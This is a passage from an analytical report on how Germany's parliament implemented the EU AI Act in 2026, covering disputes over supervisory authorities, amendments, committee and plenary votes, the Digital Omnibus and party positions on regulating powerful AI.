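The public hearing followed three days later, on 23 March. According to the Bundestag's committee report, the ten experts included the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur, the BSI and the federal data protection authority, three agencies that were to get new tasks and money under the bill. The others came from the consumer association, the industry groups Bitkom and KI-Bundesverband, the civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, the appliedAI Institute and two academic institutions. The committee had decided on 25 February to hold the hearing, before the bill had formally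 reached the Bundestag. That saved time, but it meant the experts testified before the Länder had formally stated their objections in the Bundesrat's opinion, adopted on 27 March.

### The Länder ask for a federal authority

The Länder were largely willing to give up powers that the federal government largely did not want. The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to take over from the product regulators as well, and called for centralised market surveillance nationwide. The Bundesregierung (2026) published these objections together with its reply.

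The Bundesrat argued mainly that specialists are scarce. If the federal level and every Land built up their own teams, they would compete for the same few people and might judge identical systems differently. For example, one Land develops tax software on behalf of all of them, and under the bill up to sixteen authorities could each have to assess it. The Bundesrat proposed that the first assessment should count everywhere and that a Land should be allowed to hand over its supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. In December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had named the AI Act as an area where tasks should be pooled.

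The government gave two replies, which are not equally convincing. On products, it argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or toy that contains it, so one authority should examine both. Companies would also keep dealing with the authority they already know. This is a sound argument for keeping the product regulators, and the competence centre can make up for some of their lack of AI expertise.

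The government seriously doubted that the constitution allows a federal authority to supervise AI in the offices of the Länder. It cited the ban on mixed administration, which requires federal and Länder authorities to take their decisions separately. For the same reason, the competence centre may advise a Land's authority but not decide for it. This constitutional objection explains why the law could not simply transfer supervision of Länder offices to the Bundesnetzagentur, but it is a weaker answer to the proposal for voluntary treaties. The government promised only to examine that proposal and the one on tax software, and the coalition's amendment contained neither.

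The Länder also considered the estimate of 28,000 euros for their one-off costs unrealistic and wanted the federal government to pay. The government replied that it had extrapolated its figures from Länder that account for 76.5 per cent of all such surveillance work, and that under Article 104a of the constitution each level pays for its own tasks. The AfD later cited the Bundesrat's complaint about duplicate structures as a reason to reject the bill, but the Bundesrat wanted to fix the problem by giving the Bundesnetzagentur more power, which was not what Jünger intended.

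### Is the UKIM independent enough?

For the UKIM's fields, the AI Act requires member states to name either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, which are set out in the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement. In committee, Die Linke argued that the UKIM probably does not meet these conditions because the same people run the chamber and the agency. The Bundesrat had raised similar doubts in March, when it asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities and warned that the European Commission might otherwise open infringement proceedings.

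The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber complies. Under the law, the UKIM acts completely independently and may not seek or accept instructions. Agency staff answer only to its members while working for it.

Die Linke's objection still has some merit. The digital ministry oversees the agency's other work on AI, so the president and vice-presidents are subject to the ministry in that work but must be independent of it in the chamber. The directive also requires an authority to have its own staff and a separate budget, whereas the UKIM uses the agency's. It is for the courts to decide whether that is enough. The Greens' proposed remedy, which would not have needed a new agency, was to organise the chamber like the coordinator for the Digital Services Act, an independent unit inside the Bundesnetzagentur with its own head.

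The dispute concerns only part of German policing, because most police officers work for the Länder. Länder authorities will supervise the AI systems these officers use, and they have to meet the same conditions of independence.

### What the coalition changed

CDU/CSU and SPD left the division of responsibilities almost unchanged and tried to make it work better. Their most important addition is a committee of federal and Länder authorities (*Bund-Länder-Ausschuss Künstliche Intelligenz*), where supervisors discuss actual cases and aim for a common approach. According to the SPD, the idea came from a practical test of the bill with authorities and companies. The exchange is not binding, so it may reduce the differences the Bundesrat feared but cannot rule them out.

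The original bill had the competence centre support other authorities on request. The amended version also lets it act on its own initiative, offering training and publishing non-binding recommendations for inspections. In its explanation, the coalition mentions discriminatory effects of AI as a possible subject. The agency must also publish a list of who is responsible for what, and the complaints system must be easy to find and use.

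The government must evaluate the new structure after 18 months and again after three years, and report to the Bundestag each time. It had already planned the three-year evaluation in its explanatory notes, so the main gain is the earlier one. The second evaluation must consider the views of companies, consumer organisations, trade unions and civil society, and whether the authorities have enough money and staff.

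Finally, the Bundesnetzagentur will keep a non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply. The AI Act requires such a national register, so the amendment filled a gap in the bill and was not a concession. Other changes were technical, including several that adapted the bill to the Digital Omnibus on AI.

In their separate resolution, the coalition groups asked the agency to develop indicators of how useful its advice to companies is. They also announced that the digital committee would discuss the Act every six months with people from public administration, business, research and civil society. They wrote that the goal of a one-stop shop "is to be pursued further". The government had already used that term for its model, in which each company keeps its familiar regulator, but the coalition evidently did not think the goal had been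 reached.

Schulz got the sandbox and a more active agency, although the law still obliges the Bundesnetzagentur to run only one sandbox. Wagner's group could claim credit for the earlier evaluation, the regular consultations and the committee with the Länder. Neither got the simpler division of responsibilities that Schätzl had hoped for.

### What became of the opposition's demands

The lead committee rejected the Greens' 21-point resolution, with CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voting against it and the Greens and Die Linke voting for it. Some of the Greens' concerns still appear in the coalition's texts in a weaker form.

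| What the Greens wanted | What the coalition adopted |
|---|---|
| An independent advisory council with its own office and budget | Discussions in the digital committee every six months |
| A competence centre with its own research and research budget | Training and recommendations on the centre's own initiative |
| Deadlines for handling complaints | An accessible, user-friendly complaints system |
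| A yearly government report to the Bundestag | Two evaluation reports |
| A public register of AI in the federal administration | Nothing comparable |
| A more independent UKIM | No change |
| Binding guidelines from the data protection authorities on data protection questions | No change |

The half-yearly discussions are a poor substitute for the advisory council. The committee decides whom to invite and when, while a council would have had a right to information and could have issued its own recommendations. The public register is the clearest loss, since Lenhard had asked for it in March and the Greens stressed it again in June. They wanted to build it from the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten*, an existing federal overview of AI applications.

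Several other Green demands also failed. They included guaranteed posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, a shared digital platform for the supervisors, explicit support for open-source developers, and a ban on training AI with personal data that the state collects under its official powers. Others concerned deepfakes and biometric surveillance.

Die Linke supported the changes because the evaluation has to include civil society and the people affected, but the UKIM's structure did not change. The AfD got none of the cuts it wanted.

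### The votes of 10 and 11 June 2026

The AfD and the Greens voted against the coalition's amended bill in the lead committee on 10 June, the AfD because it considered the new supervision bloated and the Greens because they found it too weak. Die Linke abstained. Die Linke had joined the coalition in voting for the amendment itself, while the Greens abstained and only the AfD opposed it. Die Linke voted against the coalition's resolution, and the AfD and the Greens abstained.

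The Greens voted for the amendment and abstained on the bill in the culture committee, but they opposed the bill in the other five committees.

The committee also recommended rejecting the Greens' motion of October 2025. According to the Bundestag's report, CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD opposed the motion and only the Greens supported it. The SPD argued that the bill already met the motion's central aims. Die Linke abstained because it thought the newer resolution had made the motion unnecessary.

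On 11 June, the plenary followed the committee on all these points, passing the amended bill and the coalition's resolution and rejecting the Greens' motion, according to the official minutes of the Bundestag (2026). The minutes give only the results, so each group's position is known for the committee but not for the final vote, though it was probably the same.

The law was promulgated in July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The UKIM's first annual report is due by 31 March 2027, and the government must complete its first evaluation around the start of 2028.

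## Do today's rapporteurs want AI rules loosened or tightened?

While the Bundestag was deciding which authorities should supervise AI, the EU was already changing the rules they will enforce, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Because this is EU legislation, the rapporteurs could again only press their own government, which supported it. They argued about the Omnibus mainly in March 2026, at the first reading of the KI-MIG. On 12 June, the day after the KI-MIG passed, they debated a much more radical AfD motion.

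### What the Digital Omnibus changes

The biggest change is a delay to most high-risk duties. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to meet them were not ready. In November 2025, the European Commission therefore proposed delaying the start until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment software and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

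Under the original Act, a company that used AI for a safety function in an industrial robot would have had to meet both the EU's machinery rules and the Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus treats machinery separately and leaves such products largely to the machinery regulation. According to the Bundestag's committee report on the KI-MIG, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation.

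On 12 June, Thomas Jarzombek (CDU), a parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, described further relief (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 84. Sitzung*, 2026). Concessions that the Act had reserved for very small companies would now cover firms with up to 750 employees. He also mentioned a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, so the Omnibus tightens the Act in one respect while loosening it in several others.

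The Council had approved the changes in principle by the time the digital committee voted on the KI-MIG. The EU planned to complete the procedure before 2 August 2026, because the original high-risk duties would otherwise apply from that date.

### What each group thinks of it

The CDU/CSU's clearest statement came from Hansjörg Durz, who chairs the digital committee. According to the Bundestag's record of the first reading in March, he said the AI Act was not yet friendly enough to innovation and called the European simplification extremely necessary. He thanked the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, for the relief already negotiated and asked for more. But he also said AI needs clear guardrails and the EU is the right place to set them. The group wants a lighter AI Act, as it did in 2023, and is not asking for its repeal.

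Wagner said that the negotiations were moving in a better direction "in some areas". Her example was a ban on pornographic AI tools where the person shown has not consented. She referred to the actor and presenter Collien Fernandes. Fake accounts had circulated altered images of Fernandes, including pornographic deepfakes, for years. Wagner also asked the justice minister for tough criminal penalties under German law. She did not say whether she supported the delay for high-risk systems. Schätzl, also of the SPD, said that deregulation does not guarantee innovation and that clever regulation does not automatically prevent it. He trusted Wildberger to strike the right balance.

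Wagner's general defence of the AI Act was that regulation will not stop innovations that serve people, and that any it does stop do not serve people. This argument is circular, and it leaves out the small firms the CDU/CSU worries about, which have useful products but can't afford to prove compliance.

Lenhard accused the government of trying to weaken protection in Brussels because the big technology lobby wanted it to. That can't be the whole explanation, since the relief for machinery mainly helps industrial manufacturers, many of them German. Her colleague Brantner called the AI Act "our first line of defence" but accepted that some of it might need careful, limited easing. The Greens' resolution on the KI-MIG asked the government to leave the Act's rules for security agencies untouched and to make it a crime to violate someone's personality rights with a deepfake.

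Lemke opposed the delay outright. She argued that it suited the government, because authorities could go on introducing high-risk systems in the meantime. Her example was data analysis software from the US company Palantir, which police in some Länder already use. A later start does let more high-risk systems escape the duties, because the original Act generally exempts those in service before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. But public authorities must bring their existing high-risk systems into line by August 2030, so the exemption would not protect police software permanently.

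In the June committee meeting, Die Linke said the government should resist any attempt at EU level to postpone or weaken AI rules. Lemke also attacked a plan to allow AI training with personal data without consent. The plan was part of a proposal on data protection and other digital laws that the Commission had presented together with the Omnibus on AI.

The AfD rejects the Act itself. When Brantner said in March that the party wanted to scrap it completely, Jünger called out "Richtig!" (correct). He had earlier called for minimal implementation and ended by telling the coalition to send its bill back to the European Commission.

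### Die Linke's two motions of March 2026

Die Linke put two motions of its own before the Bundestag at the first reading. Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) filed motion 21/4758, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* ("Taking the social risks of AI applications seriously"), on 17 March.

When Lemke presented the motion, she called for open algorithms and training data because of the risk of discrimination. She said an AI system adopts and amplifies any racist or sexist prejudices in its data. In a welfare office, this would hurt people who have few means of challenging a decision. She added that it is impossible to say why an AI system decides as it does, and that citizens are entitled to a state that does not treat them arbitrarily. The Act partly addresses this concern by giving people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a significant part in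 certain decisions about them. But an authority can explain only what it understands about its software, which supports her demand for more openness from suppliers.

Her other main demand was payment for everyone whose work has gone into an AI system. She meant artists, authors and journalists, but also the workers, many of them in Kenya, who label training data for more than ten hours a day on low pay. Lemke's claim that creators do not receive a cent from generative AI was too sweeping, since some publishers, including Germany's Axel Springer, have sold licences to OpenAI. Most individual creators have no such contract. EU copyright law lets companies analyse works that are lawfully accessible online unless the rights holder objects, so a general right to payment would require changing copyright law as well as the AI Act.

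The second motion, 21/4759, calls for public spaces without automated biometric recognition. Donata Vogtschmidt is its first signatory. The AI Act limits real-time identification but allows the police to search recorded footage afterwards under certain conditions. Lemke said the motion would close this gap. The Greens asked for the same in their June resolution on the KI-MIG.

Germany could do this without waiting for the EU, because the Act expressly allows member states to pass stricter laws on biometric identification. The Bundestag could bind the federal police, while the Länder would have to change their own police laws. This makes the motion more practical than most demands for a stricter AI Act, though the coalition would have to agree.

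Replying to Die Linke in the same debate, Schulz argued that the greatest danger is that Germany might leave AI to others and fall behind, rather than that it might use AI wrongly. He said that blocking AI would mean blocking the medicine of the future and the defence of democracy. He also said that his home city of Berlin suffers a cyberattack every two seconds, often with the help of AI, and that Germany can defend itself only if its AI capabilities exceed those of its attackers.

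This is a good reason to build up German expertise, but it has little bearing on Lemke's two demands, which Schulz did not discuss. A developer can disclose its training data and still build strong cyber defences. Paying creators is a more serious obstacle because it would raise the cost of training, and Schulz could have made that argument.

### The debate of 12 June 2026

The AfD's motion 21/6354, with Jünger as first signatory, is titled "Bringing Germany into the AI future". Ruben Rupp opened the debate by saying that everything depends on cheap energy. The AfD wanted to return to nuclear power, stop the coal phase-out and end the sanctions on Russia so that Germany could buy Russian gas and oil again. Rupp called for a cut of 80 per cent or more in EU bureaucracy, "if not a reset of the EU". He also wanted the use of AI to be subject to ethical conditions and humans to have the last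 word.

Jünger conceded that the government was taking many of the right steps. But he said that the KI-MIG massively obstructed small and medium-sized firms, and that Germany should invest instead of regulating. He wanted better conditions for private venture capital and promised tools for rejecting EU bureaucracy. National law has no such tool for the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. To escape it, Germany would have to win a majority in Brussels for repeal, break EU law or leave the Union.

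Lenhard concentrated on that last possibility. She said the AfD's demand for a new organisation with access to the EU's single market amounted to leaving the EU without saying so. Germany would then, she said, face China and the United States alone, when China planned to spend almost 300 billion dollars on AI and the United States half a trillion. She argued that only the EU is large enough to take on the big technology companies. Much of the rest of her speech was about Russia, nuclear power and the AfD's effect on skilled immigrants.

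Wagner defended the rules more directly, saying that people in the EU should be able to rely on AI products being checked for safety and health risks, as other products are. She considered this an advantage over the United States and China. She also accused the AfD of writing nothing about the dangers of AI to democracy, such as deepfake videos and calls in election campaigns. AfD members shouted that point 7 of the motion dealt with this. Rupp had mentioned safety mechanisms in his speech, but only in general terms, without naming deepfakes or elections.

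Lemke was the only rapporteur to demand rules stricter than the AI Act, above all to prevent damage to democratic processes. She warned that a few technology companies could steer public debate if people asked the companies' chatbots instead of reading original sources. She also worried about a state replacing its staff with AI, which she said would carry out inhumane orders that an official could refuse.

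Schulz did not speak that day. For the CDU/CSU, Joachim Ebmeyer said that data centres in Germany pay almost twice as much for electricity as those in France or the Netherlands. He also contrasted the 20 billion euros that Europe had announced for large AI computing centres with the more than 600 billion dollars planned by US companies. Repealing the AI Act would not close these gaps. The AfD's own emphasis on energy also suggests that German AI faces problems that repeal would not solve, and neither Jünger nor Rupp named a German AI product that the Act had stopped.

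Jünger also promoted a second AfD motion, for a "KI-Airbus". The printed motion describes a publicly coordinated European platform for basic AI technologies under German leadership, modelled on Airbus and the research centre CERN. The Greens' Andrea Lübcke found it odd that a party which constantly attacks the state and bureaucracy wanted the state to run such a project. Speakers from all the other groups opposed the AfD's proposals.

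### The most capable and autonomous systems

Much of this argument was about particular uses of AI, such as face recognition, recruitment and machinery. Systems that can plan and act on their own raise a different problem, because one system can do many things its developer did not foresee.

Jünger had raised this before the Omnibus debate. In July 2025, he and other AfD members asked the government how it planned to keep control of AI systems that modify themselves and act autonomously. They warned that existing dangers could persist or grow worse without comprehensive implementation in research, development and oversight. The introduction to their question described the AI Act as the first comprehensive and binding legal framework for AI. These statements are hard to reconcile with Jünger's agreement eight months later that the Act should be repealed, since that would also remove the binding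 duties for the most powerful models.

By June 2026 the coalition was discussing the subject too. Jarzombek said the government was setting up an AI Safety Institute to better assess new models. Holger Mann of the SPD accused the AfD of ignoring warnings from Nobel laureates and leading developers such as Anthropic, which he said wanted a pause. Ralph Brinkhaus of the CDU/CSU asked what would happen if AI replaced well over half of human work within two decades and only two or three companies owned the knowledge behind it. He wanted the Bundestag to discuss this before it was too late, but proposed no new rules for developers.

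The Greens wanted both independence and control in AI. In a motion of 2 July, Lenhard and colleagues called for "AI made in Europe". According to the Bundestag's text, the US government had put Anthropic's newest models under export controls in June, cutting off foreign users, which the Greens called a wake-up call for Europe. On 25 September the Bundestag debated AI regulation at the Greens' request. Members of several groups called for more safety and greater independence in AI, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).

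The Greens then filed a motion for stricter safety rules for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI. According to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026), published on 29 October, the group wants the German government to strengthen state control structures and press for binding safety requirements. The motion focuses on what a system can do, whereas Lenhard's examples in March were mostly about particular uses, such as deciding on loans and job applications.

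Germany can do only part of this alone. It can pay for experts and testing facilities, and the planned AI Safety Institute would be an obvious place for them. But new duties for the developers of the most powerful models would have to come from the EU.

Independence and control also depend on each other more than people usually assume when they argue over loosening or tightening the rules. EU rules can bind a foreign developer that offers its model in Europe, but they cannot force a developer to offer one or stop Washington from cutting off access. A European model would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign developers, but it would need safety rules of its own and would not make foreign systems any safer.

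The Green party, as distinct from its parliamentary group, took up both aims at its conference in Berlin in early December. According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026), the party wants to shape AI development in Europe rather than slow it down, with the state as a major customer. It also warned about the electricity use and climate impact of AI data centres.
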